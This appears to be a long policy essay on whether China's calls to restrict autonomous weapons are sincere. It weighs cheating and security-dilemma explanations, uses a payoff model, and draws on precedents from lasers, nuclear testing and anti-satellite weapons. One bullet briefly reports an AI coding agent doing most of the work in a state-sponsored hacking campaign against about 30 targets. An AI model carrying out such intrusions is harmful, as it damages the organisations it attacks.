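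She said China might be practicing legal warfare, but cited no PLA text that applied the idea to autonomous weapons. She also pointed to research by the political scientist Iain Johnston showing that China after Mao had sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrained it. We can't infer how China would treat a particular treaty from a doctrine of using law against rivals.

The most memorable evidence in Kania's commentary is the timing of the air force's drone swarm contest. Details of the contest came out on the day China's delegation in Geneva called for a ban. The contest was meant to evaluate progress in fully autonomous swarms and explore new ways of fighting with them. The timing looks damning, as if China had called for a ban while announcing a program to build the banned weapons.

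The date may well be a coincidence. According to Marcus Clay, a researcher at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, the Chinese army had been holding contests for unmanned systems since 2016. Its equipment department sets the events through research institutes and opens them to both soldiers and civilians. The 2018 army contest included autonomous vehicles that had to scout and strike in mountainous terrain. Such contests were becoming routine, so one was likely to coincide with a diplomatic announcement eventually.

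A government trying to conceal its plans would also have had good reason to publish the contest details on a different day. The timing suggests that nobody compared the two announcements, or that someone did and saw no contradiction. Strictly, they didn't contradict each other, because the proposed ban covered only use. The contest is good evidence that the air force wanted autonomous swarms, but the timing doesn't strengthen that evidence.

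Ambiguity is weak evidence of insincerity, because an undecided government will be vague too, and a government has less need to lie when it makes a vague commitment than a specific one. China had also become much more specific by 2022 about which weapons it would ban.

### Other powers keep their options open too

Keeping options open is normal among military powers. By 2018 the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain had all explicitly rejected proposals for a ban. Kania noted in a 2020 study that militaries worldwide, including the American and Russian ones, were pursuing autonomy and AI-enabled weapons. Gerald Mako writes for the Lieber Institute that China reveals very little about how it conducts the legal reviews of new weapons that a treaty requires, but he finds other major powers similarly unwilling to share information about the autonomous weapons they are building.

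Comparing China with the United States and Russia only partly defends it, because those two countries are more open about opposing a ban. At the November 2026 Review Conference, the United States favored voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons, according to JURIST. China wants much of the same freedom to build weapons but also wants credit for supporting a treaty. This is the best argument that its position is misleading, even if it has no secret plan.

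Allen replies that states often deplore arms races while taking part in them, but a government could deplore a race without being troubled by it. Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials were worried. One told Allen in private that AI "will lower the threshold of military action," since states might attack more readily if they risked no casualties. Others worried about misperception and accidental escalation. China similarly argued in its 2016 paper that autonomous weapons would make war more frequent.

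But talking privately to a visiting American analyst is still a form of diplomacy. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and one of the most prominent voices on the subject, said in July 2018 that countries should cooperate to prevent the threat from AI. Allen notes that she plays an important role in advancing Chinese interests before American think tanks.

A September 2018 white paper is better evidence because it advised the Chinese government. In it, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an influential government think tank, urged Beijing to avoid AI arms races. This shows that the concern existed inside the Chinese system and wasn't voiced only to foreigners, but it doesn't show that Xi or the PLA shared it.

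### The claim that Beijing intends to cheat

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes a much more serious version of the accusation. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think China has two reasons for strongly preferring international arms control on AI.

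The first explanation is that "Beijing intends to cheat." According to this argument, American courts and officials enforce treaties at home, so Chinese leaders know the United States would mostly obey any rules it accepted. The Communist Party could make sure that nobody in China obeyed them, giving China an advantage over the United States.

The second is that China is behind in some critical areas, especially foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which many AI products depend) and the hardware to run them. China would therefore benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up.

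Dodge and Hochberg cite no source for either reason. The evidence elsewhere in their article is mostly about other countries or other kinds of agreement:

- **Trade.** They accuse China of enjoying the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent enforcement. As an example, they cite an article on the decline of the American telecom equipment industry. If the charge is right, it says something about China's general attitude to rules. But trade partners often tolerate violations because they profit from the relationship, whereas a rival that discovered banned weapons would have strong reasons to respond.
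- **Germany and the Soviet Union.** Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and Dodge and Hochberg consider the Soviet record on arms control extremely poor. These cases show that authoritarian governments sometimes cheat. They don't show that China will, and Germany had accepted its terms after losing a war, while China would help to write any treaty in Geneva.
- **Espionage.** In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets, with about four successful intrusions. The tool did 80 to 90 percent of the work by itself. Only months earlier, China's premier had proposed a new global organization for AI cooperation. This is good evidence of hypocrisy, but governments that spy on each other can still keep arms agreements.

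None of this involves China breaching an arms control treaty. Dodge and Hochberg cite a US State Department report on compliance with such treaties, but only for Russia's violations. China's record under the arms control treaties it has joined would be much more relevant than its record on trade.

The argument that China would have the opportunity to cheat is more convincing. The same AI model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign, so an inspector has nothing to count. Autonomous weapons pose a similar problem because their autonomy depends on software. A secret violation would probably also be riskier for an American government, which has to reckon with Congress, independent courts and the press. Other governments therefore have good reason to demand verification from China, though the opportunity to cheat doesn't show that China plans to.

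The article is also mainly about controlling AI in general, and its argument doesn't transfer easily to the ban China has proposed in Geneva. China isn't known to be building any weapon that ban would cover, so it would have nothing to gain by cheating. Anyone who agrees with Allen that the ban would be useless therefore has little reason to think China proposed it in order to break it. China could gain by cheating on a broader ban, but it has been in no hurry to get one, which would be odd if it hoped to trap its rivals in a treaty.

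Dodge and Hochberg's second reason is more plausible because it requires no cheating. Suppose states could measure a military capability, and the United States were at 90 and China at 60. If both accepted a ceiling of 100, the United States would soon have to stop and China could legally catch up. If both instead agreed to freeze immediately, the gap of 30 would become permanent. A country that is behind should therefore favor ceilings above its own level and oppose freezes.

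China's requests broadly fit this pattern. It has opposed the pursuit of "absolute military advantage," a restriction that would affect the leading country most, and has never proposed a general ban on developing autonomous weapons. But this explanation works best for advanced models and chips. China is a leading maker and exporter of drones, so a limit on drones might constrain it sooner than it would constrain many other countries.

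In their conclusion, Dodge and Hochberg make the milder claim that China will accept AI arms control only as far as its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it. One could say much the same of most governments, including those that keep their agreements.

### Credit and pressure at little cost

Even if China never intends to cheat, calling for limits could improve its reputation and create difficulties for the United States. According to Edwards, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favor of a legally binding instrument, so China's calls could please many governments. It was easy for China to stand out in 2018 because the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council had all rejected a ban. Mako calls China's position "an undeniably comfortable one with little risk."

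Kania suggested that China might also want to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion about such weapons. If China and the United States both endorsed a vague rule, American voters and activists could hold Washington to it, while few people in China could do the same to Beijing. As one sign of this difference, Allen notes that only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter for a ban on autonomous weapons worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. He cautions that the evidence on Chinese researchers' views is limited, and the number may partly reflect who heard about the letter.

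There is little sign that any such pressure has worked, since the United States was still resisting treaty negotiations in November 2026. China could have kept trying anyway, because repeating a position paper takes almost no effort.

The reputation motive has a similar problem, since China passed up easy chances to improve its image over the Seoul blueprint and the 2025 UN resolution. It has also opened itself to criticism, because other governments can now cite its white paper's rejection of an AI arms race whenever it unveils a new drone swarm. This risk of embarrassment is too small to show that China is sincere, but it makes it less likely that its policy is only about publicity.

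A government can benefit from a proposal and still mean it. A cyclist who campaigns for lower speed limits hopes to gain from them and sincerely wants them adopted. China could want limits because they would restrain the United States, and be willing to comply with them for as long as they did so. Other governments might find such a treaty unfair, but that wouldn't show that China was lying.

### Cheating, expecting failure and wanting an uneven treaty

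Critics often merge three claims that are hard to combine: that China plans to cheat on a treaty, that it expects no treaty, and that it seeks a treaty that would bind other states more. Cheating is useful only if a treaty exists and other states obey it, so a government that is counting on the talks to fail gains nothing from planning to cheat. A government may also have no need to cheat if it gets a treaty that favors it.

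There is no direct public evidence that China plans to cheat on a treaty on autonomous weapons. The claim that it does rests on analogies and on the fact that cheating would be hard to detect. China's proposals don't include inspections, which could reflect a plan to cheat but could also reflect a wish to protect military secrets.

China probably expected no treaty, although no Chinese official is known to have said so. The United States and Russia were opposed and could veto one, so any competent delegation would have seen that agreement was unlikely. But expecting failure isn't dishonest in itself. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries pressed for a binding protocol at the Review Conference, where any country could likewise block agreement, and nobody doubts that they wanted one. It is unknown whether China would still support a treaty that was about to be adopted, because none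 has come close enough to force it to decide.

The only claim with direct evidence, which comes from China's own papers, is that China wants a treaty that would restrict other countries more than itself. The ban it proposed in 2022 would not restrict any known Chinese program, and its calls for restraint would constrain the leading military power most. The wording shows what the rules would do but not why China chose them, though the pattern is consistent enough that China probably intended it. The 2022 ban, which defines prohibited weapons by five traits, is less one-sided than this suggests because it would not restrict American weapons either.

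This is also the least damaging of the three claims. Governments routinely draft rules to suit themselves, and other states can respond by demanding a wider definition, a ban on development or inspections. Better wording alone would not help if China were determined to cheat.

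## Would China accept limits if its rivals did too?

A government can want a treaty that favors it and still prefer a balanced treaty to an arms race. If it doubts that its rivals would keep such a treaty, it will go on arming, even though its calls for limits may be sincere. This is the conditional preference explanation, which draws on an idea that international relations scholars have used for decades.

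The American political scientist John Herz described the "security dilemma" in 1950. No world authority protects states from each other, so each has to arm for its own defense. Its neighbors can't be sure that the weapons are only for defense, so they arm too, and all of them end up less secure even if none planned to attack. Xiao Qian, the deputy head of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing, finds many features of this dilemma in the AI rivalry between China and the United States, in a contribution to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. No binding treaty governs AI, each government suspects the other's intentions, and China sees the export controls that the United States justifies on security grounds as an attempt to hold it back.

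### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose China and a rival must each decide whether to build a new autonomous weapon, and neither learns the other's decision until later. The table uses invented numbers to show what each outcome is worth to China.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **China restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **China arms** | 3 | 2 |

China does best here if it and its rival both hold back, because it saves money and runs less risk of an accidental war. Arming alone would give it an advantage, but it would have to pay for the weapons and face a frightened rival. An arms race is worse than either, and holding back alone is the worst outcome.

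Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is worth 4*p* to China on average, since it gets 4 if the rival also holds back and nothing if the rival arms. Arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as arming only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least two thirds. If China thinks there is an even chance that its rival will hold back, it will arm, even though it would prefer that neither side did.

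A more opportunistic government might value arming alone at 5, because it hopes to use the advantage. Arming is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would be at least as good only if *p* were 2 or more, which is impossible for a probability, so this government will arm even if it is certain that its rival won't.

| Chance that the rival restrains itself | Value of restraint | Value of arming to the wary government | Value of arming to the opportunistic government |
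|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Two thirds | 2.67 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Below two thirds, both kinds of government build the weapon. Both can also sincerely call for mutual restraint, because each values it at 4 and an arms race at 2. Above two thirds, the wary government would stop building, while the opportunistic one would sign a treaty and break it.

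The United States and Russia were both resisting a treaty in November 2026, so Chinese leaders would have had to be very trusting to put the chance of restraint at two thirds. China may also need to trust more than one rival. If it thought the United States and India were each 80 percent likely to hold back, independently of each other, the chance that both would is only 64 percent.

Chinese scholars differ on whether their government is wary or opportunistic. Xiao's account fits a wary one. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), argues that military AI is "not simply" a security dilemma, because China and the United States both want to use the technology to change the balance in their own favor. This view is closer to the opportunistic case, and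 it is candid for a Chinese academic writing about China. Qi still recommends a channel for clarifying AI accidents during a crisis, and thinks the two countries could eventually share some information about how they test military AI.

Inspections could restrain even an opportunistic government. Suppose inspectors might catch a secret program, and the rival arms as soon as they do. A government that cheats then gets 5 if it escapes notice and 2 if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is more than one third, cheating is worth less on average than the 4 it would get from complying.

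Autonomous weapons, however, are very hard to inspect. Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense, explains in his reply to Sisson that AI software with military uses will probably run on both civilian and military networks, and that a drone with AI looks much like one without it. Inspectors would need such close access that each side would fear espionage. Because violations would be hard to detect, a wary government would have little trust in its rivals, and an opportunistic one would be tempted to cheat.

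### Evidence of fear

The conditional preference explanation is right only if China fears an arms race and is willing to stop if others do. There is much more evidence of the fear than of the willingness.

Some of the evidence that China might accept mutual limits comes from the worries about AI and war that Chinese officials shared privately with Gregory Allen in 2018. Allen wrote in his report for CNAS that they also knew a good deal about the cybersecurity risks of AI systems, which suggests that they had studied the subject and weren't just repeating a slogan. A scholar at a PLA think tank favored something like arms control for military robots but expected AI to be hard to monitor. Someone with those views could want mutual restraint, think it unlikely, and advise China to keep building without contradiction.

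Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, called in 2018 for cooperation against the threat from AI. She was more cautious in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), written with John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. She expected a global consensus on a total ban to be hard to reach, and called the militarization of AI "all but inevitable." She wanted countries to hold AI weapons to existing international law, agree on where they must not be used, and show restraint. Her position could reflect a desire for limits with little hope of getting them, or a defense of a government that meant to keep building military AI.

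In a later essay, *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu blames Washington for showing little willingness to work with China on AI rules. The only military AI program she names is American, and she doesn't mention the PLA's.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Fu and John Allen were reporting on a "track two" dialogue (unofficial talks between experts and former officials) that Brookings and CISS began in October 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped start it, recalls in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that people in both capitals were talking about an arms race while the two governments hardly communicated about AI. He hoped the two countries could work out norms that would spread to others, as he thought had happened with nuclear nonproliferation.

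By June 2026 the group had met 14 times. The participants discussed forbidden targets, human oversight, and the data used to train weapons. The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to clarify what people still had to do. Both teams affirmed that AI weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also found that they were using the same words differently, so they published a glossary in August 2024.

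Kahl, who led the American team, says human control over nuclear launch decisions was one of the points the experts agreed on, and notes that Xi and Biden later endorsed it in Lima. The talks may have helped prepare the Chinese side for that commitment, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Xiao Qian said at the same Brookings event that the experts had built trust with each other, but that tension between the governments had limited their progress.

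The dialogue is good evidence that some well-connected Chinese experts take the risks seriously, since they have kept meeting through seven years of worsening relations. It is weaker evidence that the government does, because nothing the experts agree on binds the PLA.

### What Chinese military writers say to each other

Articles in Chinese professional journals are a useful check on what foreigners hear. Two studies from CSET, a Georgetown research center, systematically reviewed them.

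In the earlier study, CSET analyzed 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defense engineers and academics at leading universities. These experts believed that AI would undermine strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power is tempted to strike first. They most often argued that AI could cause miscalculation or escalation and make it harder to retaliate after an attack. They worried especially about American systems, including a long-range anti-ship missile that might overwhelm Chinese air defenses and software that finds and exploits flaws in computer networks.

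They also tended to overestimate the United States, sometimes relying on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and forces. CSET compares this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead. Exaggerating a rival's strength makes restraint look more dangerous. If China believed that holding back alone was worth −2 instead of 0, the wary government in the example would need to be 80 percent sure, rather than two thirds sure, that its rival would hold back too before it stopped building.

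*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), the later study, covers 130 articles published between 2020 and 2022, concentrating on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing and fielding military AI. Authors affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, people in the defense industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Many thought the PLA was still behind the US military. Many were also wary of using AI that wasn't trustworthy enough, because it could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on China's own troops.

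Bresnick selected the 59 articles because they discussed problems, so they can't show how common such worries are among Chinese military writers. Some of the worry is also about losing, since the writers feared that unreliable AI would make weapons less effective. An officer can believe that without wanting a treaty. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues similarly found in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognize that AI could create vulnerabilities for an enemy to exploit.

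*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, reviews Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons. China relies on hiding its missiles, many of them on mobile launchers, so that enough would survive an attack to strike back. Chinese analysts fear that American AI could sort through surveillance data quickly enough to find the missiles. The United States could then threaten them with conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, and better missile defenses might stop many of the missiles that survived.

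Some of these analysts describe the security dilemma almost exactly. They expect major powers to seek the ability to find and destroy each other's nuclear forces even if none intends to strike first, and they expect distrust to drive an arms race in military AI. But Yuan finds them generally confident that nuclear deterrence will hold, partly because states can harden, hide and duplicate their forces. They have fairly little trust in AI and want people to remain central to nuclear decisions.

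### What this writing reveals about China's leaders

None of these authors decides Chinese policy, and each group has reasons to slant what it writes. Someone talking to Americans may want to reassure them or put pressure on their government. CISS takes research commissions from China's foreign ministry, according to Xiao and colleagues, so its publications are a reasonable guide to what the ministry can tolerate, but they aren't independent evidence that the ministry is sincere.

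Professional articles in Chinese are less likely to be propaganda for foreigners. Bresnick thinks their authors had little reason to mislead, because they were writing mainly for other Chinese defense experts. But an engineer may exaggerate the American threat to win funding, and an officer may avoid criticizing the PLA to get promoted. Censors can also remove whole publications. Bresnick doesn't claim that the authors influence the PLA, and some may not know what its most secret programs can do.

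The most persuasive evidence is that officials told Gregory Allen that AI could cause accidental escalation while Chinese experts were telling each other the same thing in journals that few foreigners read. The officials are unlikely to have invented the concern for Allen's benefit, since their own military's writers independently shared it. China's leaders depend on such experts for advice, so they have probably heard of the danger, but outsiders can't tell how much weight they give it.

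The two kinds of writing differ more in what they recommend. Fu and the CISS scholars propose talks and norms. Authors in the professional journals list technologies that China should develop to overcome its weaknesses, and CSET found that they often used the American lead to argue for faster work on intelligent weapons. This fits a security dilemma, but it shows only that they are afraid and want to arm, not that they would stop if the United States did. CSET concluded that it was unclear whether, or how far, China would reciprocate American restraint.

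### Limits for the stronger side

The balance of power may matter more to China than its rivals' promises. A weaker state gains from rules that restrain a stronger one, so it may sincerely want limits while it is behind but lose interest in them as it catches up.

China has worried about being behind. In its 2019 defense white paper, it listed "technology surprise" and a widening technological gap among its fears, as Kania noted in a 2020 Brookings study. China also objects to other technologies in which the United States leads. APLN's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* describes Chinese opposition to huge satellite networks such as Starlink, which China sees as a source of power imbalances.

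In the example, catching up could change a government's mind. As China's weapons improve, it might gain more from being the only one to arm. If the value of arming alone rose from 3 to 3.5, China would have to be 80 percent sure that its rival would hold back before restraint became the better choice. At 4 it would have to be certain, and above 4 no assurance would be enough. The government would then have gone from wary to opportunistic, even with the same leaders and no change in their honesty.

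The timing only loosely fits this explanation. China's support for a binding protocol had already weakened by 2018, but the writers Bresnick studied still thought the PLA was behind several years later. China's leaders may have been judging by civilian AI, where they already considered China one of two "giants" by mid-2018, according to CNAS. Yuan reports that by 2026 China was rapidly narrowing the military gap as well, so its interest in limits should have been fading. It was still reportedly open to a new protocol at that November's Review Conference, though it gave up little by saying so.

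Many Chinese strategists see AI as the way to stop being weaker than their rivals, so China's weakness does not necessarily make it want limits on military AI. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the CMC, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, according to Bresnick. A Chinese think tank scholar told Gregory Allen that the United States would probably spend too much on maintaining its mature weapons and too little on the new ones that could make them obsolete. China was investing in cheap autonomous submarines, for example, to threaten American aircraft carriers.

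A ban on such submarines would leave the carriers in service and take away China's inexpensive answer to them. If Chinese leaders believe this argument, their weakness in older weapons gives them a reason to oppose limits on autonomous ones. They might still want to restrict American AI that could find their nuclear missiles. A country that is behind in some areas and hopeful in others would probably support some limits and resist others, and might prefer to keep its proposals general until it knew which limits to support.

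### A decision nobody has had to make

China's leaders may not know what they would accept. No treaty on autonomous weapons is ready to sign, so they have had no urgent reason to decide. The payoffs in the example are fixed before the game starts, but a real government may work out its preferences only when it has to choose.

Yuan calls China's positions on military AI "ambivalent." Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, gives a more recent example. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to restart official talks on AI, two years after the only previous round. By September, Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion. Those talks cover far more than weapons, and China may have had a private agenda. But Xiao wants the talks to succeed and works at an institute that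 does research for the foreign ministry, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible.

Xi has made specific commitments when an American president made them with him, as in Lima and, by Bessent's account, in Shenzhen. This suggests that China can take a definite position when its top leader has to. But these commitments required little of China, so they don't show what Xi would decide if a commitment meant giving up a weapon.

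Indecision explains why China's papers are vague better than it explains why China is building AI weapons. Xi has repeatedly ordered the PLA to speed up intelligentization, so the decision to build is quite settled. In Fu and Allen, John Allen pointed out that governments will be less willing to give up AI weapons once they have paid for them and built them into their military plans. A long delay may therefore commit China's leaders to these weapons before they decide whether to accept limits.

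### Conditions that China has not stated

The claim that China would accept limits if its rivals did too is hard to refute unless someone specifies beforehand how much reassurance China would need. If China rejects a proposal, its defenders can say that it didn't yet trust its rivals. If it accepts the next one, they can say that trust had improved.

At the 2024 Seoul summit, China refused to endorse principles that the United States accepted, which seems to count against the idea that China was waiting for its rival to accept limits first. A voluntary endorsement may have offered China little reassurance, but the same could be said of almost any American step short of dismantling weapons in front of inspectors, which makes the idea hard to test.

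China has not said what would be enough for it to accept limits. It supports treaty negotiations "when the conditions are mature," but hasn't listed those conditions. Its public promises aren't conditional on American behavior. At the REAIM summit in February 2026, a Chinese official said that China would advance military intelligentization and refrain from an AI arms race, according to Geopolitechs. He referred to global military trends and China's security needs, but didn't offer to slow down if another country did. The idea that China would accept limits if its rivals did is therefore an inference by analysts, based mostly on the fact that it would explain China's record.

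In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Su and Yuan (2023) doubted that China would propose any rule restricting the development of military AI, given how quickly it was adding AI to its own forces. They also noted that China's calls for "responsible" development are open to interpretation because China doesn't define the term. So far they have been right about rules on development, since China has asked only for self-restraint.

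China has not proposed any inspections, which also weakens the conditional preference explanation, because a government held back mainly by distrust should want ways to check on its rivals. The explanation could still be right, since a military that believes it is behind may want both a treaty and secrecy.

China could let others test its position without opening its bases to inspection. For example, it could offer to stop fielding swarms that attack without human approval if the United States did the same and both announced their swarm exercises in advance. Kahl has proposed such announcements. If Washington accepted and China backed out, it would be much harder to argue that China was only waiting for its rival. Chinese negotiators may have a tactical reason not to make such an offer in public, since the United States could treat it as an opening bid and ask for more.

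## What did China do in earlier arms control cases?

China has never had to choose between autonomous weapons and a finished treaty against them, but it has faced similar choices. Since the 1990s it has joined a ban on blinding lasers, signed a treaty against nuclear testing and campaigned against weapons in space. Enough time has passed in each case to compare what China said with what it did.

### Blinding lasers

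In the spring of 1995, the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco exhibited a "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. The company advertised injuring people's eyesight as one of its major uses, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns* identifies the weapon as the ZM-87, a portable laser that Norinco also showed in the United Arab Emirates. The United States also wanted such weapons, and on August 31 it approved a contract for 50 prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser.

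Six weeks later, on October 13, the CCW's first review conference adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons in Vienna (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). China joined the protocol in 1998.

The fate of the ZM-87 is poorly documented, but Chinese forces kept weapons of this general type. In December 2015 the PLA's official newspaper announced that Chinese soldiers had laser guns, according to Popular Science's *Chinese Soldiers Have Laser Guns*. RSIS (2018), a Singapore research institute, lists five Chinese laser guns that dazzle soldiers or their sensors, two of which have "blinding laser weapon" in their names.

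Owning these guns doesn't break the protocol, which covers only use and transfer. States may also still dazzle soldiers temporarily or damage their equipment. To prove a breach, someone would have to show that China had designed a particular gun to cause lasting blindness and had then used or sold it. A manufacturer can make that intent hard to prove by advertising the gun as a weapon against sensors, which Norinco had no reason to do in 1995.

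By joining the protocol, China gave up an export product and the right to blind enemy soldiers, a real but small sacrifice. When it proposed the protocol as a model for autonomous weapons in 2016, it had 18 years' experience of how little such a rule restricted its own forces. It also had an innocent reason to choose the laser protocol, which is the CCW's best-known example of a ban that states adopted before anyone had used the weapon widely in war. Anyone proposing an early ban on another weapon would naturally cite it.

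### Nuclear testing

China conducted 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, while the United States conducted more than a thousand. In September 1996, less than two months after its last announced test, China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions.

This was a more demanding commitment than the laser protocol because it restricted how China could develop new warheads. It also favored countries that already had plenty of test data. A government that is behind would normally oppose such a freeze, so China's signature is some of the best evidence that it will accept limits that put it at a disadvantage. But China kept testing until the treaty was almost ready, and presumably learned much of what it most needed to know.

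Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which can't take effect until both do. China may be waiting for the United States to ratify first, which would fit the conditional preference explanation. But if China didn't intend to test again, it could have ratified first without giving up much militarily, and it hasn't done so in 30 years.

The United States began to voice suspicions about China's conduct in 2019, when the State Department said China had probably carried out several nuclear weapons-related tests or experiments the year before. It did not conclude that China had broken its commitment. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020. According to Xiaodon Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), this was the first direct American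 accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno also said that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons of TNT.

China's foreign ministry called the allegations "outright lies" in a statement reported by Dawn. It accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests and urged the United States to recommit to the testing moratorium. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before making the accusation. Washington therefore had a motive to find a Chinese violation. But China may also have had a motive to test, since OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) suggests that China's short testing record could make further tests attractive.

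The seismic evidence is inconclusive. The treaty organization's monitoring network recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart, on the day in question. The organization's head said it was impossible to determine the cause from this data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the region of China's Lop Nur test site that could fit an explosion, but said a natural earthquake could produce a similar pattern. As of mid-February, no other government had confirmed the allegation, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

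DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling," or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. A 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences estimated that decoupling in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. At that rate, a 400-ton test would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The monitoring network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. Comparing new signals with those from past tests at a known site might lower that threshold to a few tens of tons or less, so a muffled 400-ton test might still be noticed. Smaller muffled tests might go undetected, and according to the 2012 study, tests below 100 tons could still help with weapon safety and with developing simple low-yield weapons.

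Inspectors could help settle the question, but the treaty allows inspections only once it takes effect. China's signature suggests that it does not reject inspections outright, although it has never proposed them for autonomous weapons.

### The satellite that China destroyed

China's defense white papers from 1998 to 2004 repeatedly called for a treaty to keep weapons out of space. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Motives and Implications Behind China's ASAT Test*, China's proposed text would have barred states from putting weapons in orbit or using force against objects in space. The quoted wording would have prohibited attacking other countries' satellites, but not developing a ground-based missile that could hit them.

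On January 11, 2007, a missile of this kind destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite. China said nothing until after the White House disclosed the test a week later. A foreign ministry spokesman then would neither confirm nor deny it, and the defense ministry dismissed the reports as hearsay. The foreign ministry confirmed the test on January 23, adding that China still opposed an arms race in space.

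The debate that followed closely resembled the current one about AI. In a 2007 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Michael Swaine thought the foreign ministry had been "entirely in the dark" and that President Hu Jintao might have been the only leader outside the units involved who knew. Others distrusted the treaty campaign, including John Tkacik, who wrote *Beijing's Intentions in Space* for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

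Mulvenon, in *Rogue Warriors?*, considered three possibilities: Hu knew nothing about the program, he knew about it but not the date of the test, or he knew the date but misjudged the foreign reaction. Mulvenon found the second possibility the most plausible. He rejected a popular theory that China wanted to force the United States to negotiate. If it had, he reasoned, it would have had a statement ready, as it did on the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, when it immediately proposed a world summit on banning nuclear weapons.

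China's December 2006 white paper, published weeks before the test, left out the usual call for a space treaty, which suggested some coordination. *China's ASAT Test* (Saunders and Lutes, 2007) describes a roundtable where some experts thought someone had noticed the contradiction and removed the call. But Premier Wen Jiabao endorsed a treaty again two months after the test. One participant suggested that a few leaders had approved the program while a separate group of officers and engineers ran it, with little contact between them. This would explain both the careful omission and the clumsy response.

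Later that year, *A Different View of China's ASAT Test* (Lewis, Kulacki and Hitchens, 2007) gave an account based on conversations with Chinese people involved in the program. Engineers had worked on the technology since the early 1980s and received more money after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They tested the weapon when it was ready, and officials failed to foresee the outcry. Many people in China considered the test a mistake.

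Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, later studied Chinese military documents and conducted more than 200 interviews for a book that she discusses in ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*. After the embassy bombing, President Jiang Zemin told the military to develop new ways of putting pressure on the United States. Cunningham infers from Jiang's speeches that China decided between late 2000 and late 2002 to pursue anti-satellite weapons. If she is right, the leadership had already chosen to build these weapons when the 2004 white paper called for a space treaty, and the program was not a rogue military project.

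Even if her account is right, the foreign ministry may not have known the test was coming, since leaders can approve a program without telling their diplomats when a test will take place. Her account also doesn't settle whether China would have given up the missile for a treaty, a choice it never faced because the United States refused to negotiate one. One expert at the 2007 roundtable thought China was probably sincere about not wanting an arms race but would not accept permanent vulnerability to the United States. Analysts now make almost the same argument about AI.

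Even the purpose of China's space program is disputed. Cunningham thinks China wanted anti-satellite weapons for leverage in a conflict over Taiwan. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Military Space Strategy* (2019) argues, based on a Chinese missile force text, that China was modeling its military use of space on America's rather than pursuing a special strategy against a stronger opponent.

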